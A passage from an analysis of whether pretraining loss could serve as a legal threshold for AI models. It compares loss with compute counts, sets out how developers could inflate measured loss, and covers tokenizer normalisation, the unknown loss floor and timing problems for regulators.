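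An operation count handles o1 hardly any better than pretraining loss does, since o1's additional training probably took little compute. The two measures diverge when reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute. If it uses as much as pretraining, the operation count doubles while the pretraining loss stays the same.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how fast a loss limit would loosen. The data cover 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov predicted each model's score on Epoch AI's index from its release date and its base model's loss, and these two variables explained 90% of the variation. At a fixed loss, scores rose 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models.

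A loss limit could therefore at most halve the rate of progress, if the result carries over to the leading closed models. Ivanov thinks it is far from certain that it does. The estimate also comes from a period without a limit. If companies couldn't improve pretraining, they would put more people and chips into reinforcement learning, and the 6.9 points might rise.

Kaplan objects that a limit on pretraining loss would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. This objection is about safety as well as accuracy, because more reinforcement learning could be more dangerous. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that it has alignment problems of its own. A law that used loss only to decide who must report and test would create a weaker incentive than a ban on pushing loss below a set level, but it would still miss the next model like o3.

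### Raising the loss on purpose

A limit on pretraining loss would lead developers, who normally want a low loss, to want a high one, and a capable model can easily have a high loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z.

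Milder tricks would be enough. If one token makes up 1% of the test text and a developer trains the model to give it a one-in-a-million chance, each appearance has a loss of 13.8, which adds almost 0.14 to the average. A model with a loss of 0.70 would then measure about 0.84.

Auditors could catch something this crude by checking the loss on each token, or by briefly training the model to undo it. Larsen and colleagues worry more about changes with a legitimate purpose. A company might train its model to predict several tokens at once, switch to a different tokenizer, or add training text that happens to make the model worse on the test. Auditors would have to read the training code and inspect the datasets to decide whether such a change was evasion, and sometimes there might be no clear answer.

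Operations are harder to fake than loss. A developer may be able to raise the measured loss without giving anything up, but using fewer operations requires giving up some capability or finding a better method. Using the hardware also leaves records outside the company, such as cloud bills, whereas there is no comparable record of loss unless an outsider runs the test.

### Comparing companies

Readers can compare the slopes of Kaplan's and Pachocki's curves but not their levels, because each company tested its models on its own code. The companies' tokenizers also differ. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's splits text into many more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token.

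One tokenizer might split a passage into 1,000 tokens and another into 1,300. If two models using these tokenizers predict the passage equally well, they have the same total loss, say 760, but the first model's loss per token is 0.76 and the second's is 0.58. The second appears to be far past the window in which Pachocki expects transformative abilities, although it is no better than the first.

The standard solution to this part of the problem is to divide the total loss by the length of the text in characters or bytes. Ivanov normalised the losses in a similar way, using text published after all the models had finished training. The results were nearly the same for code, web pages and other material, which is some reassurance about OpenAI's reliance on code. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test. The test would have to stay secret, because a developer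 who had the text could train a model to do badly on it.

It is harder to say how much compute a given fall in loss represents, because no one knows the floor, the unavoidable part of the loss. Suppose the part above the floor shrinks with compute at the rate in the refitted Chinchilla formula. If the floor on OpenAI's test is 0.50, going from 0.76 to 0.70 takes about four times as much compute. If the floor is 0.65, the same step takes more than 80 times as much. A legislature that set its threshold at 0.70 therefore wouldn't know how much more compute that takes than 0.76.

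### Limits on research, and when the number is known

Larsen and colleagues support the proposal anyway, as one part of a larger set of limits. They think Pachocki's other worries, including the unknown floor, matter less because the case for slowing down is already strong. Their main concern, besides gaming, is that companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them in large runs. Capabilities could then jump if the limit ended or a company broke it, and the methods might leak in the meantime. They would therefore limit research on pretraining algorithms too. They also suspect that post-training alone may already be enough to turn current pretrained models into an AI researcher better than any human.

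Kaplan proposes tracking several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also offers to share data with OpenAI and others. Tracking several measures would have caught o3, but it lacks the appeal that a single number has for a legislature.

A legal threshold on loss also has a timing problem. A developer can count operations and estimate costs before reserving any chips, but can measure loss only once training is under way, and the final loss only at the end. Small trial runs give a forecast, but if it is 0.70 give or take 0.01, the developer can't tell which side of a 0.70 threshold the model will fall on. If the loss floor is 0.50, an error of 0.01 corresponds to about 30% in compute, the same margin that the European Commission allows in operation counts. If the floor is 0.65, it corresponds to almost a factor of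 three.

A company can keep to a voluntary limit on pretraining loss by watching the loss during the run and stopping when it reaches the limit. A legal duty that applies during training has to take effect before the final loss is known. The European rule that providers must estimate their compute before pretraining would also have to require them to forecast their loss instead, and outsiders could hardly check those forecasts.

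Pretraining loss seems better suited to catching models that a compute threshold misses. A regulator could test a finished base model trained with less than 10^25 operations and designate it if its loss matched that of models above the threshold. DeepSeek-V3 would have qualified on the day its training ended. The regulator would need access to the model and would still have to assess separately what reinforcement learning added afterwards.
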